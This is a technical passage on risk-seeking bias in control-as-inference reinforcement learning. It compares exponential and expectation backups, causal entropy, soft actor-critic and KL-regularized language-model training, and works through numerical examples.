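For example, an agent can choose between a reward of 1 now and nothing at the next step, or nothing now and a reward of 2 at the next step if the process survives. With γ = 0.9, the second option has the higher mean, 1.8 against 1. The exponential backup at α = 1 also gives it a higher value, 1.91 against 1. Now suppose the largest reward elsewhere in the environment is 10, so the programmer subtracts 10 from every reward. The exponential values become −11.30 for the first option and −12.30 for the second,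 so the agent takes the 1 now. Both expected values fall by 19, so their difference doesn't change.

Values can also be infinite even when the process has a chance of ending at each step. If every step pays r until the process ends, the exponential value is finite only when γ exp(r/α) is less than 1. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, any reward of 0.11 or more per step has infinite value, although its discounted sum is modest. Su and colleagues prove a general condition of this kind for risk-averse agents. They also show that discounting and random ending are not equivalent when the objective is sensitive to risk, using an example with a single state, a reward of −0.2 per step and γ = 0.9. The discounted return is certain to be −2, so its value is the same at any degree of risk aversion. With random ending, the average return is also −2, but the value falls as risk aversion grows. For a risk-seeking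 agent with α = 1, the value rises to −1.17. They conclude that a discount factor should not be used to model random ending when the objective is sensitive to risk.

### Two other ways to discount

A programmer who avoids random ending still has to choose between exponential utility of the whole discounted return and the recursive criterion, which applies the certainty equivalent again at every step:

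Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ α log E[exp(V(s')/α)]

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz point out that the whole-return and recursive criteria coincide when there is no discounting. With discounting, they differ because the whole-return criterion discounts the payoffs before exponentiating them, while the recursive criterion exponentiates them at full size and discounts only the result. For the gamble on 10 or −1, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the present values are as follows.

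| Criterion | Gamble one step ahead | Gamble ten steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| average discounted return | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| exponential utility of the discounted return | 6.70 | 1.36 |
| recursive | 6.93 | 2.68 |
| chance 1 − γ of ending | 7.59 | 6.64 |

The difference affects choices as well as values. An agent with the recursive criterion always prefers the gamble to a sure 1 at the same future step. An agent with the whole-return criterion prefers the gamble up to 20 steps ahead and the sure 1 from 21 steps on. If this second agent plans to take the sure 1 at step 25 but recalculates when it gets there, it will choose the gamble instead.

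Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give a risk-averse example of the same effect, due to Jaquette. Every second step, the agent chooses between two gambles. The first pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the second pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 otherwise, so the first has the higher mean, 2 against 1.4. The discount factor is ½, so the stakes of each choice are a quarter of those of the one before. At a temperature of −1, an agent using the recursive criterion picks the second, more cautious gamble every time. Under the whole-return criterion, it picks that gamble once and then always picks the first.

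Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, treat the two criteria as separate modelling choices because one controls the risk of the whole trajectory and the other controls risk at each step. Both criteria are risk-seeking when α is positive.

### A test with equal means

The gamble on 10 or −1 is awkward as a test because the right answer depends on the temperature. A better test keeps the mean fixed. Give the agent two actions with the same reward that both lead to a state worth 1, and check that it chooses each half the time. Then replace the sure 1 behind one action with an even chance of −2 or 4. The mean is still 1, so under the expectation backup the choice stays at 50%. Under the exponential backup the probability of gambling is

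cosh(3/α) / (1 + cosh(3/α))

where cosh(x) is the average of exp(x) and exp(−x). This gives 91% at α = 1, 61% at α = 3 and only 51% at α = 10, so it is best to run the test at a temperature well below the spread of the payoffs. A risk-averse backup, with a temperature of −1 in the average over next states but ordinary softmax choice at α = 1, gives 9%.

The payoffs must depend on the next state, because a program may average random rewards separately from transitions. Each next state should offer only one action, or an entropy bonus could make one of them more valuable than intended. Choices are also better evidence of risk-seeking than values. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) proves that marginal inference, which sums over the possible trajectories, gives a value at or above the planning value even when transitions are deterministic, so an inflated value isn't enough to show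 that the agent seeks risk.

Approximation error can move the choice away from 50% under either backup. If a program estimates the chance of the 4 from 100 sampled transitions, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.05. This changes the mean by 0.3, so an expectation agent at α = 1 might gamble 43% or 57% of the time. The exponential agent would still gamble 90% to 92% of the time, so the two would remain easy to distinguish. With a neural network, the errors may be larger and may differ between states. A useful control keeps two random next states behind the risky action but makes both worth 1, so that any move away from 50% is due to estimation error. Widening the spread around 1 should then have no systematic effect under the expectation backup and a growing effect under the exponential one.

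A learned model can also hide the defect. If it predicts only the average next state, it contains no environment noise, and the two backups agree. If it learns transition probabilities by counting, it may miss a rare prize. For the gamble that pays 10 or −1, ten samples contain no win 35% of the time. The risky action then has a value of −1 under both backups, and the agent gambles only 12% of the time at α = 1. The same program may gamble more often once its data include a win.

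This can take longer when the prize is rarer. A prize of 10 with probability e⁻¹⁰ (about 1 in 22,000), and otherwise nothing, has an exponential value of 0.69 at α = 1 and a mean below 0.0005. An agent needs about 22,000 tries on average to win it once. Essakine and Vernade (2026) use prizes of roughly this rarity to prove the lower bound for risk-seeking agents in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*. In the worst case, the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows as exp(G/α), where G is the largest return possible in one episode.

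For the recursive discounted criterion with rewards between 0 and 1, Mortensen and Talebi show that the number of samples needed in the worst case includes an unavoidable factor of exp(1/(α(1 − γ))), even with a simulator that can sample any state and action. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, prove that estimating the transition probabilities from counts and then planning in the resulting model achieves this exponential rate. At α = 1 the factor is about 22,000 for γ = 0.9 and 485 million for γ = 0.95. The small equal-mean test needs far fewer samples because both of its outcomes are common, so it is best to run it first with known transition probabilities and then with the learned model. If the program fails only with the known probabilities, the learned model is masking the risk-seeking.

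## Correcting the objective with fixed dynamics and causal entropy

If a program fails the equal-mean test because it uses the exponential backup, it is planning as if success could change the transition probabilities. The usual correction still assumes success but fixes those probabilities at their true values, so only the policy can adapt.

### Restricting inference to the policy

Levine presents this repair as structured variational inference. Variational inference replaces a probability distribution with the closest member of a simpler family, and "structured" means that the family keeps some of the original dependencies. Here the family contains every trajectory distribution that an agent could produce by following some policy π in the real environment:

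q(τ) = p(s₁) · Π π(a|s) · Π p(s'|s,a)

The joint probability of a trajectory τ and success is

p(τ, success) = p(s₁) · Π p(a|s) · Π p(s'|s,a) · exp(R/α)

where p(a|s) is the action prior. Jensen's inequality then gives a lower bound on the log-probability of success:

log p(success) = log E_q[p(τ, success)/q(τ)] ≥ E_q[log p(τ, success) − log q(τ)]

The right-hand side is known as the evidence lower bound, because success plays the part of the observed evidence. The first-state and transition probabilities occur in both logarithms, so they cancel. Multiplying by α leaves

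α log p(success) ≥ E_π[R − α Σ log(π(a|s)/p(a|s))]

where the average is over the trajectories that π produces under the true dynamics. With a uniform prior over a fixed number of actions, the right-hand side is the average return plus α times the entropy of the actions, up to a constant. If q could also choose its own transitions, their logarithms would not cancel, and the best choice would be the tilted dynamics.

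To find the best policy, work backwards from the last step. The log-sum-exp identity gives V(s) = α log Σ p(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/α) there. At any earlier step, an agent that takes action a receives r(s,a) and then, on average, E[V(s')]. Its policy in state s should therefore maximize

Σ π(a|s) [r(s,a) + E[V(s')] − α log(π(a|s)/p(a|s))]

This is the same problem as at the last step, with r(s,a) + E[V(s')] in place of the reward. The solution is again a softmax weighted by the prior, with

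Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')]

which is the expectation backup. The average over next states is ordinary because the agent optimizes its actions but has to accept whatever the environment does.

For the machine at α = 1, with 6 subtracted from each reward, log p(success) is −1.71 and the best value of the bound is −2.86. This gap is deliberate, because closing it would require transitions that the agent can't bring about. In most applications of variational inference, such a gap is an approximation error that researchers try to reduce.

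Running the conditioned policy in the real environment doesn't fix it, because that policy's bound is only −3.31. An agent has to use the true odds when it computes its values, not only when it acts.

### The cost of fixing the transitions

Writing the repaired backup in terms of messages shows what it gives up. If β(s) = exp(V(s)/α), the two backups become

exponential: β(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)/α) · E[β(s')]

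expectation: β(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)/α) · exp(E[log β(s')])

The exponential backup takes the arithmetic mean of the messages, and the expectation backup takes their geometric mean. For the pushed machine, the messages 0.568 and 0.0025 have an arithmetic mean of 0.285 and a geometric mean of 0.038. The arithmetic mean keeps the recursion linear in β, so standard message passing or linear algebra can solve it, but the geometric mean makes the recursion nonlinear. Levine concedes that the correction departs from the convenient framework of graphical models, then shows that it is still variational inference.

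Fixing the transitions can also make things worse in a pure goal-reaching problem, because the corrected objective uses a geometric mean over outcomes. Suppose one action reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Exact inference with equal priors chooses the better action 90% of the time. With the transitions fixed, both actions have a value of minus infinity, because failure has zero probability of counting as success, and a geometric mean that includes a zero is zero. To compare the actions, the programmer must give failure a finite penalty, and the size of that penalty then affects how strongly the agent prefers the better action.

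### Soft actor-critic and policy gradients

Algorithms that learn from experience can maximize the bound without knowing the transition probabilities. The simplest is a policy gradient, which runs the current policy, records the rewards and adjusts the policy to make rewarding actions more probable. Levine shows that the maximum-entropy version differs only in subtracting the log-probability of each action from its reward. The environment supplies the next states, so the algorithm takes an ordinary average over them.

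Soft actor-critic, which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, learns faster by reusing stored experience. One neural network, the critic, estimates Q(s,a), and another, the actor, represents the policy. For each stored step from s to s', the algorithm draws a fresh action a' from the current policy and fits the critic by least squares to the target

r(s,a) + Q(s',a') − α log π(a'|s')

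The critic is fitted by least squares to the target r + Q(s',a') − α log π(a'|s'), in practice with a discount factor on the last two terms. For a given next state, the average of Q(s',a') − α log π(a'|s') over the current policy's actions is that policy's soft value V(s'). The least-squares fit then averages over the next states that followed the same state and action, so the critic is fitted to r + E[V(s')] as long as the stored next states follow the true transition probabilities. An exponential of Q appears only when the actor moves towards the softmax policy, which involves only the actions.

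Common versions of the algorithm train two critics and use the smaller of their estimates in the target, which counteracts overestimation caused by approximation errors. The expectation backup is still needed, because two critics trained on exponential targets would both overweight lucky outcomes.

### The same recursion from causal entropy

Brian Ziebart's principle of maximum causal entropy, the subject of his 2010 thesis, leads to the expectation backup without assuming success. It starts from demonstrations rather than rewards. Each state-action pair has features φ(s,a), such as the distance travelled or the number of collisions. The method sums each feature along each demonstrated trajectory, then averages these sums across trajectories. Of the many policies that can reproduce these averages, the principle selects the one whose actions are most random given what the agent has seen so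 far.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state this as an optimization problem. Without discounting, the policy has to maximize the causal entropy

E_π[−Σ log π(a|s)]

subject to the condition that the average feature sums under π equal those of the demonstrator. Both averages under π use the true transition probabilities. The standard method for such problems gives each condition a multiplier, here a weight θ for each feature. For fixed weights, the demonstrator's averages are constants, and the remaining problem is to maximize

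E_π[Σ (θ·φ(s,a) − log π(a|s))]

This is the evidence lower bound at α = 1 with θ·φ(s,a) as the reward and no action prior. The same backward argument gives a softmax policy and Q(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a) + E[V(s')]. The temperature can stay at 1 because the weights set the scale of the reward.

The multiplier θ becomes the feature's weight in the reward, and for a single choice it can be computed directly. Suppose demonstrators choose A over B 75% of the time, and the only feature equals 1 for A and 0 for B. The matching policy must also choose A 75% of the time, so exp(θ)/(1 + exp(θ)) = 0.75 and θ = log 3 ≈ 1.10. In longer problems, the weights have no such simple formula, so the algorithm computes a policy by the expectation backup, compares its feature averages with the demonstrators', adjusts the weights and repeats.

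Causal entropy measures the uncertainty in each action without conditioning on later states. Suppose two equally likely actions lead with certainty to two different states. The causal entropy is log 2, because an observer cannot know beforehand which action the agent will take, but the entropy of the action conditional on the whole sequence of states is zero, because the next state reveals the action. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, explain that the action at each step must not depend on later states.

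Discounting is also easier with this backup. Gleave and Toyer discount the entropy at the same rate as the reward, which gives Q = r + γE[V(s')], and cite proofs that repeated backups converge to a unique solution whenever γ is below 1. The exponential backup with random ending has no such guarantee.

### Eight equivalent outcomes

Using causal entropy also prevents an error that is easy to confuse with risk-seeking. Gleave and Toyer split the entropy of a trajectory into the causal entropy of the actions and the entropy of the transitions. An agent that maximizes trajectory entropy is therefore rewarded for unpredictable transitions, regardless of where they lead.

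In a simple example, an agent chooses between two actions with zero reward. One leads to a single next state, and the other leads to one of eight next states with equal probability. All nine next states have value 0. Under causal entropy the actions have equal values, so the agent chooses each half the time. Under trajectory entropy the noisy action gets an extra α log 8, and softmax choice gives it a probability of 8/9 at any temperature. Counting trajectories also gives 8/9, because the nine trajectories have equal returns, the distribution with the highest entropy gives each a probability of 1/9, and eight of them start with the noisy action.

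The exponential backup doesn't have this problem. The average of eight equal exponentials equals any one of them, so both actions have a value of 0 and the agent chooses each half the time. Exponential tilting favors actions whose outcomes differ in value, regardless of how many outcomes there are.

Osa and colleagues give a formula for each case. In maximum-entropy models of deterministic environments, a trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(R). Applying this formula to a random environment without adding the transition probabilities gives the noisy action a probability of 8/9. Multiplying by the transition probabilities gives each of the eight noisy trajectories a weight of 1/8, so together they weigh as much as the other action's single trajectory. Osa and colleagues rewrite this second formula as a reward of R + Σ log p(s'|s,a) and call the added term a bias caused by random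 transitions. They then say that causal entropy removes the "bonus entropy" of a noisy environment. This accurately explains the noise bonus, but not the model with transition probabilities, where the added term for each noisy trajectory is −log 8 and the remaining defect is the tilting.

The two errors can occur separately or together. The table compares four backups at α = 1 on the eight-outcome choice and on the earlier equal-mean test, where the agent chooses between a sure 1 and an even chance of −2 or 4.

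| Value of an action | Chooses eight equal outcomes over one | Chooses −2 or 4 over a sure 1 |
|---|---|---|
| r + E[V(s')] | 50% | 50% |
| r + α·(entropy of s') + E[V(s')] | 89% | 67% |
| r + α log E[exp(V(s')/α)] | 50% | 91% |
| r + α log Σ exp(V(s')/α), summed over possible s' | 89% | 95% |

The backup in the second row keeps the true transitions but rewards their entropy. Its 67% comes entirely from having two outcomes, so moving the outcomes further apart would not change it. The backup in the last row lets inference choose the transitions and also leaves out their true probabilities. When k next states are equally likely, it exceeds the exponential backup by exactly α log k, so the noise bonus adds to the tilting.

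A control with two random next states, both worth 1, distinguishes the two errors. The exponential backup leaves the choice at 50%, while the noise bonus moves it to 67% even if the program uses the exact probabilities. Lowering the temperature α also distinguishes them, because it worsens the tilting but shrinks the noise bonus, which is worth 2.08α in reward for eight outcomes. The noise bonus also depends on how the programmer defines the state. Adding an irrelevant display that shows a random digit after one action would make that action more attractive under the noise bonus, but would not affect the exponential backup.

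Gleave and Toyer illustrate the tilting with an example adapted from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a sure path of two steps, or try a shortcut that reaches it half the time and otherwise leads to a state worth −100. Without discounting, a model that multiplies exp(R) by the transition probabilities gives the shortcut a probability of one third. Under the expectation backup, the shortcut has a value of −49.5 and the agent takes it about once in 10²² attempts. The tilted model prefers the shortcut if one step's delay lowers the return by more than log 2 ≈ 0.69, because the risk of failure lowers the shortcut's value in that model by only log 2.

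### Changing the model so that Bayes' rule gives the right policy

In *Bayesian Inference Approach for Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues (2023) avoid the risk-seeking policy without restricting inference. They map the problem with fixed transitions to a different problem that has the same optimal policy and that ordinary Bayesian inference can solve.

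The formulas above are enough to show how such a mapping can work. Let V be the value function of the expectation backup. Replace the true transition probabilities with pessimistic ones,

p̃(s'|s,a) = p(s'|s,a) exp(−V(s')/α)/C

where C = E[exp(−V(s')/α)], and raise the reward to

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + α KL(p||p̃)

Conditioning on success multiplies the model's pessimistic probabilities by exp(V(s')/α), so the optimism it introduces exactly offsets the pessimism and restores the true probabilities. The exponential backup in the new problem gives r̃ − α log C, which equals r + E[V(s')].

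For example, suppose that at α = 1 an action has no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state with value 2 or a state with value 0. The pessimistic model gives the better state a probability of 12% and adds 0.43 to the reward. Conditioning returns that probability to 50%, and the action's value is 1, the true average of the two state values.

However, the pessimistic model depends on V, which the calculation is supposed to find. A program has to start with a guess and alternate between updating the model and the values, or else solve the original problem first. The mapping is therefore more useful as a theoretical result than as a way to save computation. It shows that exact Bayesian inference is compatible with a risk-neutral policy, provided that the model and the reward differ from the obvious ones.

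### Planning entropy and its risk parameter

*What type of inference is planning?* approaches the problem by comparing the entropy terms of several kinds of inference. In each case, the calculation maximizes the average log-weight of a trajectory plus an entropy. Marginal inference, which control as inference uses, includes the entropy of both actions and transitions. Inference of the single most probable trajectory includes none. The paper derives a "planning" entropy that contains only the randomness of the first state and the transitions,

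H(s₁) + Σ H(s'|s,a)

The entropy of the chosen transitions, which causal entropy leaves out, would produce the noise bonus on its own, but the log-weight also contains log p(s'|s,a). The two terms combine into minus the KL divergence between the chosen transitions and the true ones, which is zero when they agree. For the action with eight outcomes, log 8 from the entropy cancels −log 8 from the weight.

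So planning entropy gives no reward for noise. It doesn't remove the risk-seeking either, because its objective is an exponential utility:

max over π of (1/λ) log E[exp(λR)]

The parameter λ corresponds to 1/α in the certainty equivalent. For any positive λ, this agent is risk-seeking, as the paper states. It differs from marginal inference in that its objective does not reward random actions. The objective becomes the average return only as λ approaches zero. The paper proves this using the penalty for changing the transitions, which is 1/λ per unit of KL divergence. As λ shrinks, the penalty grows without bound and the agent must use the true transitions.

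An appendix adds a reward for action entropy and thereby separates two temperatures that control as inference ties together. In the present notation, the backup is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1/λ) log E[exp(λV(s'))]

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

Here α controls only the randomness of the actions, and λ only the attitude to environment noise. The derivation requires αλ ≤ 1. When αλ = 1, the method coincides with marginal inference, and as λ approaches zero, it gives the recursion Levine obtained by fixing the transitions. In the equal-mean test with α = 1, the agent gambles 91% of the time at λ = 1, 61% at λ = 0.1 and 51% at λ = 0.01. A small positive λ may therefore be good enough, although how small it must be depends on the spread of the returns.

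The experiments in *What type of inference is planning?* mainly test other advantages of the method. They use problems whose state consists of many variables, each depending on only a few others. Exact planning usually takes too much computation in these problems, so the paper introduces an approximate message-passing algorithm, value belief propagation. In 5,000 small random problems with four time steps, this algorithm outperformed the other kinds of inference, including those computed exactly, when transitions were very noisy. When transitions were nearly deterministic, computing the most probable trajectory or action sequence exactly did better.

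The only possible reward in these problems was 1, given at the end. Since the return could only be 0 or 1, every increasing utility function ranks policies by their probability of success. This makes it fair to compare methods that use different values of λ, but it also means the problems can't be used to detect risk-seeking.

A second experiment tests whether a planner accounts for its ability to react later. The agent must end in a goal state, and a setting that it controls determines how much the right action depends on its current location. At the highest setting, it must react to its location, and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. At lower settings, it needs to react less, but the reward is only 0.33. A planner that looks for the best fixed sequence of actions turned the setting down and received 0.33, even though it could replan at every step. Value belief propagation left the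 setting at its highest and received 1.

The researchers also used six domains from a 2011 planning competition, each with ten problems and episodes of 40 steps. Four of the domains are almost deterministic. In the other two, Game of Life and SysAdmin, value belief propagation clearly outperformed a strong planner based on fixed action sequences. For these tests they set λ close to zero, because λ = 0 can cause numerical problems. A version that takes the limit exactly gave similar results. The main planners they compared with value belief propagation also had risk-neutral objectives. The improvement is therefore evidence for planning that takes reactions into account, but it provides little evidence about how much harm an exponential utility would do.

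The choice of λ also matters for active inference, a neuroscience theory that treats perception and action as inference. Researchers in this field took up planning entropy in 2025 and 2026. Active inference usually expresses an agent's preferences as a probability distribution over outcomes and uses the log-probability as the reward. An agent that combines such preferences with planning entropy at λ = 1 maximizes an exponential utility of this reward, so it is still risk-seeking with respect to the log-probabilities, regardless of anything the theory adds to encourage information gathering. A risk-neutral version has to fix the predicted transitions or take λ to zero.

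### Choosing among the repairs

| Repair | What it holds fixed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| variational inference with true transitions | the transition probabilities | no linear messages; failure needs a finite penalty |
| maximum causal entropy | the transition probabilities and the average features | a new planning problem after every change of weights |
| pessimistic model with a higher reward | the corrected policy | the model depends on values not yet known |
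| planning entropy | the price of changing transitions, 1/λ | risk-seeking remains unless λ is close to zero |

Fixing the transitions is the simplest choice when the rewards are given and the environment is known or can be sampled. It requires moving one average outside a logarithm, which sample-based methods such as soft actor-critic already do. Planning entropy is more attractive when the state has too many variables for an exact backup, or when a programmer wants to adjust the risk attitude separately from the randomness of the actions.

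### Preferences that remain after the correction

The corrected agent is risk-neutral about its soft value, the sum of reward and future action entropy, rather than about reward alone. Suppose that two next states give no further reward, but one offers a single action and the other offers eight equivalent actions. Their soft values are 0 and α log 8, so the agent chooses the state with eight actions 8/9 of the time. This is the same probability as in the example with eight outcomes, but here the randomness comes from the agent's own actions, and causal entropy is designed to favor it.

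The corrected objective makes the agent risk-neutral about future entropy. At α = 1, a state with four equivalent actions is worth log 4. An even chance of reaching a state with sixteen equivalent actions or a state with one has the same expected value, so the expectation backup makes the agent indifferent between the two. The exponential backup values the gamble at log 8.5, and the agent chooses it 68% of the time.

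Osa and colleagues mention a derivation from economics that makes this preference for open choices seem less strange. In John Rust's models of decision-making, an observer sees only part of what matters to a person, and random shocks represent the rest. If each action's payoff includes a shock of a suitable form, which the person sees just before choosing, the average payoff of the best action is a log-sum-exp. Having eight similar actions is then valuable because one of them is likely to turn out better than expected. This justification doesn't apply to a robot whose actions really are identical.

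An agent may also prefer a noisy action without being risk-seeking. Suppose one action leads to a state where every further choice gives a reward of 0. Another leads with equal probability to one of two states, each with the same two buttons. One button gives a reward of 3 and the other gives −3, and the state determines which is which. At α = 1, an agent that can see its state will press the better button nearly every time and earn almost 3 on average. The noisy action is then the correct choice even for an agent that cares only about average reward. A test for risk-seeking should therefore offer no useful decisions after the random outcome.

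The entropy bonus can have large effects over many steps. With four equivalent moves available, it adds 1.39α per step. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the episode ends when the agent reaches an exit. At α = 1, the agent gains a net 0.39 for every step it spends wandering, so it has a reason to avoid the exit. Lowering the temperature α to 0.1 reduces the bonus to 0.14 per step, and the agent then prefers to leave. Here, a lower temperature does bring the agent closer to maximizing average reward.

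Another remedy is to penalize the KL divergence from a uniform action prior instead of rewarding entropy. Equivalent actions then add nothing to a state's value, however many there are, and the agent gets no bonus for acting at random.

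## Log-sum-exp values in KL-regularized objectives

An agent with a KL penalty in place of an entropy bonus maximizes

E_π[r] − α KL(π||π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy. Developers of language models often train with this objective, using the model as it was before this stage of training as the reference. The best achievable value is a log-average of exponentials, which is also the formula for the certainty equivalent of a risk-seeking agent. The objective itself contains an ordinary average of the reward, however, and an agent that maximizes it correctly has no taste for environment noise.

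### The optimal policy and its value

For a single decision, the log-sum-exp identity gives the solution directly. The best policy is the reference reweighted by the exponential of the reward,

π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/α)/Z

with Z = Σ π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/α), and its value is V = α log Z. Dividing π* by π_ref gives exp((r(a) − V)/α), so an action becomes more likely than under the reference if its reward exceeds V and less likely if its reward is below V. An action that the reference never takes keeps a probability of zero, however good it is.

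Dymetman traces this solution through control theory, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and language-model training, and says that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it independently.

For large α, the value is approximately E_ref[r] + Var_ref(r)/(2α), where the mean and variance are those of the reward under the reference policy. The second term measures how much the agent can gain by choosing its actions, whereas in a gamble it would be a bonus for risk. The agent gains by moving probability towards actions with higher rewards, so the term is zero if every action that the reference policy takes has the same reward.

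### The same draw by the agent and by nature

Suppose the reference policy picks an action worth 10 with probability 0.1 and an action worth −1 otherwise. At α = 1, the value is log(0.1·e¹⁰ + 0.9·e⁻¹) = 7.70, the same as the exponential backup gave for a gamble with these payoffs. Unlike in the gamble, the agent can attain this value. The reweighted policy picks the better action 99.98% of the time, for an average reward of just under 10, and subtracting its KL divergence from the reference, 2.30, gives 7.70.

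If the environment makes the same draw, the agent receives 0.1 on average. The agent has no policy to change, so the KL penalty is zero and the objective is also 0.1. A program that still returns 7.70 includes reward that no policy can obtain.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* relates the KL cost to the number of draws in a sampling procedure. The agent draws an action from the reference, accepts it with probability exp((r − r_max)/α), where r_max is the largest reward, and draws again if it rejects the action. The accepted actions follow the reweighted policy exactly. In the example, the agent always accepts the action worth 10 and almost never accepts the other, so it needs about ten draws on average. The logarithm of ten is 2.30, which matches the KL cost. An agent can redraw its own actions because it can discard one before acting on it, but it cannot redraw an outcome, such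 as −1, that nature has already drawn.

One can check a computed value by running the policy in the real environment, averaging its reward, and subtracting α times the KL divergence of its actions from the reference. If the calculation is correct, the result equals the computed value given enough runs. If the result is much lower, the program has probably taken a log-average over something the agent doesn't control.

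### Linearly solvable control

In the control problems of Todorov and Kappen, the agent chooses the next-state probabilities itself and pays α times their KL divergence from the free, or passive, dynamics. A log-average over next states is therefore correct. With a reward r(s) for each state, the optimal value is

V(s) = r(s) + α log E[exp(V(s')/α)]

where the average uses the passive dynamics. This has the same form as the exponential backup.

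Substituting z(s) = exp(V(s)/α) turns the equation into z(s) = exp(r(s)/α) E[z(s')], which is linear in z and therefore much easier to solve. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, report testing their method on a car that has to drive down one hill and park on another. It found a controller as good as those from two standard methods, policy iteration and value iteration, and was 10 and 100 times faster respectively. They also describe the same class of problems as ones where the agent draws an action at random from its policy and that action fully determines the next state. In this description the environment contains no noise, so the exponential and expectation backups coincide.

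The class is restricted for the same reason. Dvijotham and Todorov require noise and control to be interchangeable, meaning that anything the controller can bring about could also happen by chance, and vice versa. A boat whose motor only pushes forwards doesn't meet this condition in a crosswind, because the motor can't cancel a sideways gust. A log-average over the gusts would value the boat's prospects as if it could choose favourable winds.

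Even when noise and control act in the same direction, the temperature α has to match the penalty on control. Suppose a point at position x moves to x + u + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ². The agent chooses the push u, receives a reward equal to the final position and incurs a penalty of u²/2. The best push is 1 and the value is x + ½, however large the noise is. The log-average of the reward over the uncontrolled motion is x + σ²/(2α), which equals the value only if α = σ². If σ² = 9 and α is set to 1, the log-average is x + 4.5, which overstates the agent's achievable gain over x by a factor of nine.

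Theodorou and Todorov's *Relative Entropy and Free Energy Dualities* gives the general condition for motion in continuous time. In one dimension, with a control cost of Ru²/2, the condition becomes α = Rσ². When it holds, the same number is both the certainty equivalent that a risk-seeking agent would assign to the uncontrolled motion and the average net reward that a risk-neutral agent obtains with the best control.

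The reward in this example is linear, so tilting the Gaussian only shifts its mean. With a curved reward, tilting can also narrow the Gaussian, so the objection of Rawlik and colleagues applies. Dvijotham and Todorov note that this extra freedom doesn't change the optimal control in the limit of short time steps. This is because a smooth value function is almost linear over the small distance that noise covers in a short step.

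An agent in this class can still have a risk attitude, but only through an additional term. Dvijotham and Todorov add a second player who also changes the transition probabilities. Their example has a high, steep hill, where a small disturbance can push the agent down, and a lower, gentler one. Without a second player, the agent divides its time about evenly between the hills. With a helpful second player it spends more time on the steep hill, and with an adversarial one it prefers the gentle hill. They show that the adversarial version is equivalent to control with an exponential utility of total cost.

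### Whole answers to a fixed prompt

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt followed by the tokens so far, and each action appends one more. The model samples its tokens at random, but the current state and the chosen token determine the next state. For a fixed prompt and a deterministic score, all the randomness therefore comes from the policy.

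In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on people's judgements scores the answers, and a KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference. The optimal distribution over whole answers is the reference reweighted by exp(r/α). According to *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026), proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO), two common training methods, share this solution in the limit of unlimited data. PPO is a policy gradient method, while DPO fits the policy to pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

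A model can't pick whole answers at once, but it doesn't need to. Let V(prefix) be α times the logarithm of the reference-average of exp(r/α) over all ways of completing a partial answer. The reweighted distribution then has next-token probabilities

π*(token | prefix) = π_ref(token | prefix) · exp((V(prefix + token) − V(prefix))/α)

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves a factorization of this kind for models with limited memory and rewards that are sums of terms depending on neighbouring tokens. The formula above holds without either assumption, because any distribution over sequences is a product of next-token probabilities. The KL divergence is likewise the expected sum of the divergences at each token.

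Suppose the reference model starts an answer in one of two ways with equal probability. The first opening always leads to a reward of 1. The second leads to a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. At α = 1, the reweighted language model chooses the second opening 99.9% of the time. An agent facing the same rewards under environment noise also chose the risky action 99.9% of the time, but it averaged only 0.10 per decision. The language model averages 9.99 because, after the second opening, it writes the good answer 99.98% of the time.

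The prompt comes from outside the model, so each prompt needs its own normalizing constant Z. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and their values at α = 1 are 5 and 0. If a program reweights prompts and answers together, the first prompt gets 99.3% of the weight. The ideal answer to each prompt stays the same, but a neural network trained on these weights will learn very little about the second prompt, which is harder.

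### Replies from users and tools

In a multi-turn conversation, the assistant writes only part of the text. *DiaTool-DPO* (2025), which trains assistants to call software tools, treats the user's messages and the tools' responses as states and only the assistant's messages as actions. Any randomness in the user's or tools' replies is therefore environment noise, even if the replies come from a language model similar to the assistant.

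Tools can be deterministic or random. *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (2025) represents a tool's output as a function of the model's call. This describes a calculator well, but it describes a web search or an unreliable server less well because the same call may give different results.

When a model alternates between writing messages and receiving outside ones, the correct recursion is the expectation backup, with the reference policy as the action prior. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi et al., 2024) derives this recursion, which takes an ordinary average over the outside messages and a log-average only over the model's own.

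For example, suppose a user asks an assistant to fix a slow computer, and the reference model makes a cautious or a bold suggestion with equal probability. The cautious suggestion always ends the conversation with a reward of 2. The bold one works 20% of the time, for a reward of 6. Otherwise, the user reports that something broke. The assistant can then help undo the damage, for a reward of 0, or dismiss the problem, for a reward of −4. The reference model does each half the time.

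At α = 1, both methods give the same result for the last turn, because no reply follows it. After a failure, the assistant helps 98% of the time, and the value of that state is log(½ + ½·e⁻⁴) = −0.67. At the first turn, averaging over the user's replies gives the bold suggestion a value of 0.2·6 − 0.8·0.67 = 0.66, whereas reweighting whole conversations by exp(return/α) gives it a value of log(0.2·e⁶ + 0.8·e⁻⁰·⁶⁷) = 4.40.

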